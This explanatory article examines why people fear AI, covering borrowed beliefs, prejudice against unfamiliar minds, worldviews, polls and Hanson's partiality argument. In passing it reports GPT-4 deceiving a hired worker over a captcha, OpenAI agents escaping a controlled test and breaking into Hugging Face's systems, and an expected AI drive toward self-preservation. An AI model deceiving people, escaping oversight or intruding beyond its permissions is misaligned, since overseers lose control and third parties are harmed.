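# Where fear of AI comes from: other people's warnings, unfamiliar minds and prior beliefs

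## What does it mean to say that fear of AI is a reaction to other people's ideas?

Fear of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from worry about losing a job to a chatbot to worry that a machine nobody can switch off could wipe out humanity. Warnings about human extinction came before today's chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book-length warning, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. In May 2023, a number of well-known AI scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. By the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI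 could threaten human survival.

People disagree about whether AI is dangerous and also about why some believe it is. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said in September 2026 that predictions of AI ending humanity have "no rooting in a technical reality" and come from a "doomsday cult", as Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reported. The investor Marc Andreessen had already described the public conversation as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia" in an essay on his firm a16z's site. Both men make money from AI, which is a reason to examine their claims closely but doesn't show that they are wrong.

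Critics who say that fear of AI is a reaction to other people's ideas often switch between three claims, all of which hold that the fear responds to something other than AI. The first is that frightened people picked up the belief from others. The second is that they recoil from a mind unlike their own, or from the values and ideas such a mind might hold. The third is that their general outlook had decided the question before they looked at any machine. These are claims about people, so it should be possible to test them by studying people.

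### A borrowed belief

A borrowed belief is one that a person holds because others stated it, without having observed the matter or worked it out. Most of what anybody knows is borrowed in this sense, so borrowing a belief isn't a fault in itself. Most smokers, for example, know about the risk of lung cancer from other people's research. The critics object to fear of AI because they think it started with someone who exaggerated, made the thing up, or had something to sell.

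The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI will cause human extinction. In his account, the companies drew on a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines, and the press and politicians had few means of questioning technologists. A writer in Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) wonders whether a person's position on AI depends on how deeply they absorbed films like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

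Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a good example of this process. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television viewers that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had failed to solve a captcha, the kind of visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. According to Harari, the model then went to a site where people hire workers, claimed to have a vision impairment, and tricked a human into solving the puzzle. One host called the example terrifying, and the audience of another show gasped. Amanda Gefter, who wrote the article and cites the transcripts of the test, calls Harari's version "wildly misleading", and any fear the audience took away came from that version.

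If fear of AI is mostly a reaction to other people's ideas, the most frightened people should be those who hear the most warnings or who trust the people giving them. Fear should rise sharply after a widely repeated warning, even when no AI system has changed, and fall again when someone people trust disputes it. Ball's main example seems to fit, because Coxon's posts made no new claims yet caused an uproar. But Ball also allows that the posts may have set off unease that had long been building about how fast AI was advancing and what it was doing to people's lives. In that case the fear had other sources, so this one surge of alarm can't settle which account is right.

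### An unfamiliar mind

The economist Robin Hanson, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), attributes part of the fear to prejudice against a "metal mind". He calls this othering, which means treating a group as alien and suspect because it seems unlike "us".

Psychologists use the term mind attribution for judging what sort of mind something has, and they distinguish *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, from *experience*, the capacity to feel. A driver who accuses her car of refusing to start on purpose is attributing agency to it, and when she apologises to her dog for treading on its paw, she is attributing experience. In a study by Gray and colleagues, summarised in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, people judged 13 characters on both scales. They rated robots below adult humans on each, but the gap was much larger for experience. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*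 suggests this is because people are not surprised by agency in machines, which are built to compute and carry out tasks, but regard the ability to feel as a mark of being human. People therefore tend to imagine machines as capable of scheming but without sympathy, which could unsettle them before they hear any argument about risk.

In a second form of this explanation, people fear what an AI might think. A stock example is Bostrom's imagined machine that sets out to turn the universe into paper clips. In *Creative blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think about anything a human can, and denies that such ideas are the real problem. He argues that an exceptionally creative person who turned to evil has always been able to do enormous harm, and that the struggle between good and evil ideas long predates computers. In a recorded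 talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he holds that AGIs would be people and that shackling their thinking would be slavery. On Deutsch's view, then, the "other people" whose ideas are feared would include the machines.

If the othering account is right, fear should be strongest in people who see the greatest difference between humans and machines, regardless of what they have read. It should grow as machines begin to seem to have minds or behave oddly, and fade with everyday contact. Contact would do less for someone who fears alien values, because that person would want evidence about what the machine is trying to achieve. Othering also starts to be a weaker explanation here, because whether an AI would hold murderous values is a question about AI itself, and someone who worries about it may be right or wrong.

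### A worldview that came first

A worldview is a person's general assumptions about how fast the world changes, what minds are and whom to trust, held before they consider AI. Such assumptions affect how people interpret the same evidence. For example, a doctor who has spent twenty years in a village practice hears a cough and expects a cold, while a doctor from a tuberculosis ward hears the same cough and orders an X-ray.

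Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, define a worldview more fully in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their definition also includes a vocabulary, habits of reading evidence, predictions and possibly values, and all these parts support each other. Their example is a recurring misunderstanding with the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). That team keeps asking what the world will look like in 2027 or 2035, and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think writing such scenarios is only meaningful within the *AI 2027* team's worldview.

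Sankar's "cult" is a hostile statement of the same idea. He blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and stresses that its prophecies date back to the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing". An essay on the Social Science Research Council's site compares AI apocalypse stories with older religious ones and finds that they share a sequence: a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a climax at which survival is at stake, and a rescue. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is more even-handed, tracing the bold predictions of AI researchers in general to their worldviews, as well as to vague theory and opportunism.

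The early date is weaker evidence than Sankar supposes. A belief from 2003 cannot have been a response to the systems of 2026, but any forecast has to come before the event it predicts. Virologists who warned of a pandemic in 2003 were not a cult just because their warnings came early.

If the worldview explanation is right, fear of AI should correlate with opinions on quite different subjects, and neither events nor arguments should change it much. Sankar made a more specific prediction in a 2025 interview, quoted in Blaze Media's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026): "The people who have religion are the most skeptical." If so, secular people should be more afraid of AI, or at least more attracted to the idea of a godlike machine, which seems to be what he was talking about.

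There is some evidence for worldviews among specialists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI training and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field then gave each participant one of four readings at random, three of them warnings and one an ordinary news story, and opinions barely changed. Stubborn worldviews would produce this result, but a short passage is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, too few to detect a modest effect.

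The table sets the predictions side by side. The last row is the plain alternative, that people fear AI because of what AI does.

| Explanation | Who should be most afraid | When fear should rise | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed belief | People who hear many warnings, or trust those who give them | After a widely repeated warning or film, even if no system has changed | A trusted voice on the other side; a correction of the story |
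| Unfamiliar mind | People who see a deep gulf between humans and machines | When machines seem minded or behave strangely | Everyday acquaintance; signs that a machine shares human values |
| Prior worldview | People with certain views on change, minds and authority | Rarely; one event alarms one camp and leaves the other calm | A change of general outlook |
| AI itself | People who know what the systems can do | After a leap in ability or an accident | Tests that show people can control the systems |

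In practice, the rows are hard to tell apart. Field also asked participants how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risk overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field interprets this to mean that some sceptics have not encountered the arguments. A critic could answer that the others got their fear from the safety literature. Or perhaps people who already thought of AI as an agent went looking for that literature. A survey taken at a single point in time is consistent with all three explanations.

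### Fear of what, and whose fear

"Fear of AI" can mean at least three different fears: of extinction or loss of control, of harm that people do with AI, and of losing work. The strongest form of the first is fear of existential risk, which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines as a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction is one of the paper's four classes of existential risk. The others are permanent stagnation, a future that reaches technological maturity in a form flawed beyond repair, and one that reaches it in good shape but is ruined afterwards. All four involve a permanent loss, unlike a disaster from which people can recover.

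Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its biology. He would not automatically count it as a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, though many people would. So someone who fears the replacement of humans as such and someone who fears existential risk in Bostrom's sense could disagree about the same future, and only the fear of replacement looks much like othering.

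Most worry about AI is about what humans will do with it. In a Quinnipiac poll where people had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. Experts' concerns are spread across many risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 percent. In the surveys that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews, the public's main concerns were jobs, privacy and loss of control, and fewer people feared an existential catastrophe.

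This matters for the unfamiliar-mind explanation, which can only apply to fears that the machine itself will do harm. A weaver could fear losing his living to a power loom without having any opinion about the loom's mind, and someone who fears a swindler with a voice-cloning program is afraid of a person. These kinds of fear sometimes overlap. Hanson, who thinks most AI fears are overblown, takes seriously a sudden shift to an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. He argues that most people own neither AIs nor the things AIs need, so they would lose their ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve.

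"The people who most fear AI" is just as ambiguous. It can mean specialists who give catastrophe a high probability (nicknamed "p(doom)"), or members of the public who report the most worry. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives specialists' figures ranging from 0 percent, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent, for the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. It puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 percent, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* puts him at 10 to 20 percent, so these figures are only rough.

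Very high figures are also unusual among researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave high estimates. Before a Harvard event on the subject, audience members gave a mean of 50.5 percent in answer to a slightly different question, but they had chosen to attend. Polls of the general public usually ask about concern instead of probability, and a person can be "somewhat concerned" about a one percent chance or a fifty percent one.

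Borrowing from others is a natural explanation for public fear of AI, since hardly anyone outside the field can examine an unreleased AI system. It explains less well why the people who started the warnings were afraid. Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he did not get the idea from them, and Ball's account explains who amplified the fear better than who invented it. Sankar's explanation fits the AI industry better than the public. Effective altruism may well shape opinion inside some AI companies, but 73 percent of American adults can't all be effective altruists.

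### The same explanations, applied to the sceptics

This section calls people who give AI catastrophe a substantial probability the concerned, and those who give it a very low one the sceptics. Every explanation above applies to the sceptics too. A television viewer who accepts Sankar's word that the predictions have no technical basis has borrowed a belief, and so has a voter who repeats Donald Trump's view, which Salon reports, that the AI apocalypse is a "hoax". The Salon writer describes language models as little more than the predictive text on a phone. That may be a sound technical judgement, or the writer may be refusing to recognise a mind because it is built so unlike ours. The explanation from worldviews applies as well, because Field's "controllable tool" cluster is as much a set of linked assumptions as its rival.

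Both sides also accuse each other of motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. The essay *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people "would like it to be true", and its author admits to the same wish. Sankar says much the same of the transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry humans beyond their biological limits. He thinks that for them AGI becomes "what they wish were true". These accusations are easy to make because almost everyone in the debate has several possible motives. The heads of AI companies, for example, have put the chance of doom at roughly 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build AI. They might be advertising the power of their products or admitting something that hurts their business.

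Why people fear AI has no direct bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because a belief can be true whatever caused it. A child who thinks the stove is hot only because her father told her so may still be right.

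## Did the public learn to fear AI from events, from experts or from fiction?

Hardly anyone has seen an AI system do something dangerous. People hear about such dangers from journalists, colleagues, politicians and films, and these sources can make a danger seem larger or smaller than it is. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the *social amplification of risk framework* to explain how this happens. They wanted to understand why the public sometimes reacts strongly to a hazard that experts consider minor, and barely reacts to one that experts consider serious.

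The process starts with a signal, which is any news about a hazard, such as an accident or a scientific report. In 1979, for example, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and nobody died. People and organisations then relay the signal. These "amplification stations", as they are known in the framework, include scientists, reporters, campaigners, public agencies and the neighbour who telephones with the news. Each of them picks out some details, drops others and adds an interpretation, so a report of a stuck valve at Three Mile Island can be presented as proof that nobody can control nuclear power. Then the public responds. People change their opinions, and some also change their behaviour. Tens of thousands left the area around the reactor. The secondary effects come last and can reach much further than the original damage. They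 include lawsuits, insurance costs, new regulation and lost trust in institutions. Any of these can act as a new signal and start the process again.

The same process can also make a risk seem smaller. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes lung cancer, but it is hard to make interesting on television, and most householders never think about it.

"Amplified" can be read as "exaggerated" only where somebody has an independent measure of the hazard. Researchers can measure the radiation dose from a reactor leak, but for human extinction by AI they have only specialists' estimates, which disagree greatly. The framework can therefore describe how people came to worry about AI without settling whether they worry too much.

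### Warnings without an accident

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied this framework to AI. They used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study when and how people began to associate AI with risk on a significant scale, and what kind of risk they had in mind. They found that people mostly associated AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014.

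Several famous people warned of an AI disaster that autumn, though none happened. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in the summer, Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in October, and in early December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Neri and Cozman conclude that experts who took public positions, rather than actual disasters, had changed how people perceived AI risk. They also mention secondary effects, some neutral or even good, such as new companies and institutes and a White House policy initiative.

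The spread of AI doomsday scenarios between 2014 and 2018 is the clearest historical case for the borrowed-belief explanation, because it started with people's opinions. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, credits Hawking and Musk with popularising these scenarios and influencing policy debate in those years, and adds that they had little or no knowledge of AI programming. Krakovna (2015) complained on the site of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, that the media were fixed on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. She pointed readers to a review of what prominent AI researchers thought, some of whom had also made strong statements about extreme risk. So the public seems to have taken the idea from celebrities, although some specialists held it too.

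The method limits what we can conclude from this. Tweets show what Twitter users talk about, and those users were never a representative sample of the public. Somebody who shares a headline about Hawking may be frightened, amused or scornful. The study also infers cause from timing. The paper acknowledges that tracing how the idea spread from person to person would require a further study using network analysis.

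Neri and Cozman's finding that experts mattered more than disasters partly reflects how few AI disasters there were before 2018. The nearest thing to one was probably the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, with automated trading heavily involved. It doesn't seem to have made people afraid of AI, which mildly supports Neri and Cozman, though people could easily have blamed bankers instead.

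Surveys give a rather different picture from Twitter. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) combined surveys of about 1,000 people each in 2018 and 2021 with some 7.5 million tweets, and found a constant concern with risks such as the dehumanisation of services, at 86 percent. For *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to give the main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27 percent, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18 percent mentioned the accuracy of information, and 17 percent people's ability to control AI. One of the people worried about control wrote that society would be too slow to regulate the technology, a concern that bears little resemblance to *The Terminator*. Existential risk may have dominated posts about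 AI risk without being people's main worry.

### What films can and can't explain

Fiction about AI came before Hawking's warnings, and almost everybody has seen some of it. In a 2019 paper, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal reported a nationally representative UK survey that gave people eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots, which suggests that many of them got their picture of it from films. But because respondents were only reacting to stories they were given, the survey can't show that people who dislike the idea of a machine uprising learned to dislike it from a film.

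It is also hard to find a population that hasn't seen the films. A reader's *Book Review* (2021) of Hugo Neri's book on the subject describes one attempt at a comparison, in which Western fiction has robot villains and Westerners fear robots, while Japan is fond of them. The review attributes Japan's fondness partly to Shinto, the impact of the Second World War and strict immigration policy, so the films could explain very little of the difference in attitudes.

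In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* himself when a reporter asked him about AI, and said that people relate to it. But his number one concern was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. The film seems to have given him a familiar way to talk about AI more than it caused his main fear. He is only one person, but his example suggests that mentions of *The Terminator* are weak evidence that the film caused people's fear.

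Timing also counts against fiction as the main cause of recent changes in concern. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and has been on television ever since. A constant influence can help explain why people are concerned at all, but not why concern rises in one year and falls in another. According to the publisher's description, Neri's *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* describes comics, television and films converging with public warnings from Hawking and Musk. In the framework's terms, the films would affect how people interpret a signal. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the same warning frightens people more if they already have a picture of the danger. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the fiction and the warning separately.

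### What a frightening headline does

Experiments can at least show whether warnings have any effect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and published the results in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harm it was already doing, or described its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them.

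The headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about it. No AI system changed while people were reading, so this is direct evidence that a warning alone can increase fear. But the headlines didn't reduce participants' concern about immediate harms, which remained much higher than their concern about existential ones. The University of Zurich presented this as the first systematic data on the common complaint that apocalyptic talk distracts people from present problems.

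That complaint is partly about institutions, but the experiments tested individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out in a review of the literature that a person may be able to worry about two things at once while a funding body or regulator still neglects one of them. The experiments also measured answers given soon after people read a few headlines, so they don't show how long the extra concern lasts or what happens to someone who reads such headlines every week for years.

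Warnings work better on some audiences than on others. Field's specialists hardly changed their views after reading one, perhaps because they already knew the arguments. The research firm Engagious found a similar limit among the public. In its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), it told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The borrowed-belief explanation predicts roughly this pattern, since people should borrow beliefs from those they trust, but the result also means that a famous person's warning can't account for fear in everybody who hears it.

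### What changed after ChatGPT

Repeated polls are more useful here than single ones because they can show a rise. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives six years of answers to a question about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. In 2021, 37 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited, as were 38 percent in 2022. The share rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

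According to the questionnaire results from Pew Research Center (2026), the jump happened between a survey on 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and one that ended on 6 August 2023. In between, people got used to ChatGPT, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, and AI scientists signed the statement on extinction. YouGov (2023), a polling company, found a similar jump in Britain. After six years of asking, it recorded a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. It mentions both the new programs and the warnings as background.

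The new AI systems and the warnings arrived together, so the polls can't show which mattered more. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and that faster development then gave people more reason to worry about existential risk. The paper is responding to critics who think that talk of doom created the hype, and its account fits the poll dates. Warnings may still have mattered, because ChatGPT is polite and writes essays and recipes, and many people may not have seen why it was frightening until someone told them.

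No explanation easily accounts for why concern stayed flat after 2023. AI systems became far more capable between August 2023 and June 2026, so concern should have grown if people were reacting to what AI can do. Prominent people also kept issuing warnings, which should have raised concern if people mostly learned their fear from others. But the flat total combines opposite movements in the two political parties. The survey question is also about daily life, so some respondents may think of customer-service chatbots and not consider human extinction.

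On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent. In November, YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43 percent were concerned. A survey a year later found that 36 percent were concerned, MarketingProfs reported, but 49 percent among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov (2025) then found that concern rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent at the end of June.

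Concern about extinction fell by about ten points from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2024, while AI improved. This fits the borrowed-belief explanation, in which a burst of warnings raised concern and it fell as the warnings became old news. The six-point rise in 2025 is less certain. The June survey had a margin of error of about four points, and if the March survey had a similar margin, the margin for the difference between them is nearly six. In any case, the rise came a year before the incidents of 2026, so they could not have caused it.

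An answer to this question doesn't necessarily show how likely a person thinks extinction is, as a commenter points out in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*. YouGov also found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did. Some of the 46 percent may have been concerned about most things that could kill everybody.

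People who say AI is likely to cause human extinction don't always act as if they believe it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27 percent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter thought AI could end humanity but didn't rank it as an important issue. They may have picked up the belief from other people without thinking through what would follow from it. They may also feel that voting won't help, or be in the habit of giving pollsters dramatic answers.

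### A breach in July and an essay in September

The summer of 2026 brought an actual incident of the kind missing from the period Neri and Cozman studied. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into its systems. OpenAI revealed that summer that the agents were its own and had escaped from a controlled test. Warnings followed in September. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, called for slower development.

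About eight weeks passed between the disclosure of the breach and Amodei's essay. Polls should show fear rising in late July and August if the breach itself frightened people, but not until September if the warnings did. The table compares answers to questions that pollsters asked both before and after at least one of these dates.

| Question | Before 16 July | 16 July to 11 September | From 12 September |
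|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | Below 39% in every poll since March | 36% in August | 39% (poll ended 20 September) |
| AI is developing too fast (three different pollsters) | 59% (Fox News, January) | 63% (YouGov, 25–27 July) | 64% (AP-NORC, published in October) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | Little different in March | No poll | 53% (published 30 September) |
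| People don't trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | 67% (June 2025) | 73% (25–27 July) | No poll |

The Reuters/Ipsos question is the best of these because the same pollster asked it repeatedly before and after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the September figure was the highest since the question began in March. But with 1,277 respondents, a three-point change between two polls could be due to chance. Sixty-nine percent said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, so missing the news doesn't explain why the change was so small. The question is about AI's current effect on society, so a person could become much more afraid of the future without changing their answer.

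The apparent steady rise in the share of people who say AI is moving too fast may come mostly from how the pollsters handle people without an opinion. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the January Fox News figures as 59 percent too quickly, 33 percent the right pace and 6 percent too slowly, which leaves almost nobody undecided. In July, YouGov (2026) had 63, 24 and 2 percent, so about one in nine gave no view. Among people who gave a view, "too fast" got about 60 percent in January, 71 percent in July and 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll, which suggests a rise after the breach and a fall after the warnings. Neither pattern is reliable, because three pollsters with different wordings and samples can easily differ by this much when opinion hasn't moved.

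One company ran both polls that show distrust of AI's ethics rising from 67 to 73 percent, but the polls were a year apart and may have offered different answer options. The 2025 figure counted people who trusted AI "not much" or "not at all". Quinnipiac's comparison, from March to September, covers both the breach and the warnings, and Quinnipiac describes the answers as little changed. Its March poll, published under a headline about Americans' souring views on AI, had already found growing pessimism about AI's impact on daily life.

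These polls suggest that neither the breach nor the warnings transformed the public's general opinion of AI. The evidence that fear of extinction grew is stronger. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance. Both groups lived through the same incidents and could hear the same warnings, so whatever raised concern affected liberals much more than conservatives.

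It is much less clear when that rise happened. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, and 41 percent were concerned, including 46 percent of Democrats. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should logically also fear that a technology will, so these figures suggest that much of the increase among liberals came after March. But people don't answer surveys so logically, and the word "AI" may bring extinction to mind in a way that "a technology" doesn't. Also, not every Democrat is a liberal. An August reading of the original question would have been far more useful.

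The other September polls used new questions, so they show how much concern there was but not how much it had risen. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Comparing this with YouGov's 43 percent from 2025 doesn't show a rise of thirty points, because YouGov's question was about the end of the human race. A potential threat to survival is much less extreme, so more people will naturally say that it concerns them.

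Politico's poll asked about the size of the risk instead. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The first two groups, 37 percent together, aren't directly comparable with the 27 percent of voters who called extinction likely in June, because a risk can be significant without being likely.

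The Quinnipiac poll found that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, even though agents had just caused the year's most famous incident. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found the same order. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use them to do it. If the public had simply absorbed the September warnings, which were largely about losing control of AI, we would expect the opposite order. But no earlier poll asked either question in the same words, so the gap may have been wider before the summer.

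The polls also complicate the idea that people borrow beliefs from those they trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Perhaps people take a warning more seriously when it seems to go against the speaker's interest, as a smoker might listen to a tobacco executive who told him to quit. That would make company leaders effective at spreading fear of AI even among people who otherwise distrust them.

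LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Among those aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. In the framework, giving up a product is a typical public response, and lost sales would be a secondary effect. However, people are often poor judges of why they do things, and someone who had already got bored with a chatbot may have cited the warnings because they seemed a more respectable reason. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry after a week of warnings, but those warnings had followed a summer of incidents.

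More polls in August would have helped with the timing, but they would not have separated the effect of the event from the effect of the experts' warnings. Almost nobody experienced the Hugging Face breach. People learned that it had happened, and what it meant, from AI companies, outside investigators and reporters. The September warnings then reached a public that had just heard of AI agents breaking into another company, which may have made the warnings more persuasive. In its report of the 73 percent, Quinnipiac wrote that the poll followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that covers both the event and the experts.

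## Is fear of AI a prejudice against unfamiliar minds?

Human hackers break into companies all the time, and hardly anyone takes it as a sign that humanity might end, but some people do when AI agents are responsible. Robin Hanson, the economist who describes fear of AI as othering, thinks people hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold other humans to because they feel that machines are on the other side. He developed this idea in 2023, in several essays and recorded conversations with more than a dozen people who had views on AI risk.

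### Hanson's argument

Hanson gives his fullest statement in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post that tries to explain why the two sides in these conversations kept talking past each other. Taken together with his other essays from that year, the argument has five steps:

1. People differ in how *partial* they feel to humans over AIs. Someone who is partial to a group favours it by more than they personally gain from doing so, like a football fan who wants the local team to win but has no money on the match.
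2. People who are more partial to humans also think worse of AIs. They expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive, more alike and more able to organise a violent revolt. They also tend to believe in a fixed human core that will keep our descendants recognisable however much else changes.
3. These opinions concern different subjects, and Hanson would find it puzzling that they go together unless something connected them. He takes the correlation as evidence that partiality is driving all of them.
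4. The partiality comes from an evolved instinct to side with one's own group, which people have extended to a case it doesn't fit.
5. People should therefore put less trust in the feeling, and in the fears that come from it.

Hanson calls this his "best one-factor model" of the disagreement. A one-factor model explains several things with a single hidden cause. For example, if the best spellers in a class also write the best essays, their teacher might attribute both skills to how much they read at home.

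Hanson covers the evolutionary step in a separate post, *Fertile Factions*. He calls a group "fertile" if its members carry more of your genes or memes (ideas and habits that people copy from each other) than other people do. His examples include ethnicities, religions, professions and fandoms. Natural selection can favour loyalty to a group like that, but not loyalty to your own generation against later ones, because the later ones will carry your genes and memes too. Hanson suggests that evolution gave people many particular loyalties, which they generalised into a simple habit of backing whoever seems most like them. He compares this to sex, which evolved because it produces children, though people also want it when it can't.

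In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are our descendants rather than a rival tribe, because their makers are giving them human things such as laughter, friendship, law and democracy. He imagines someone who wants to ban people from leaving Earth in case the settlers' descendants one day outnumber those who stayed. He finds it strange to side with those who stay, since no space people exist yet and anyone's descendants could be among them. Hanson thinks people who oppose AI make the same mistake about the space of possible minds.

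One problem with this step is that the comparison works only if AIs would carry on our memes, which people who fear AI doubt. A reader of *Fertile Factions* objected that artificial minds might be completely alien to us, in which case supporting them would end our memes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, raised a similar point in a conversation with Hanson. According to Lantz's paraphrase in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, when Hanson said that AIs could inherit human choices such as democracy, Mowshowitz replied that nobody knows how to make that happen.

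The other problem is that natural selection doesn't determine what people should value. A couple who decide not to have children are doing badly by evolutionary standards, but their decision may still be well reasoned. Hanson's better reason for distrusting the feeling is that many philosophers are suspicious of any moral intuition that favours the person who has it or their group.

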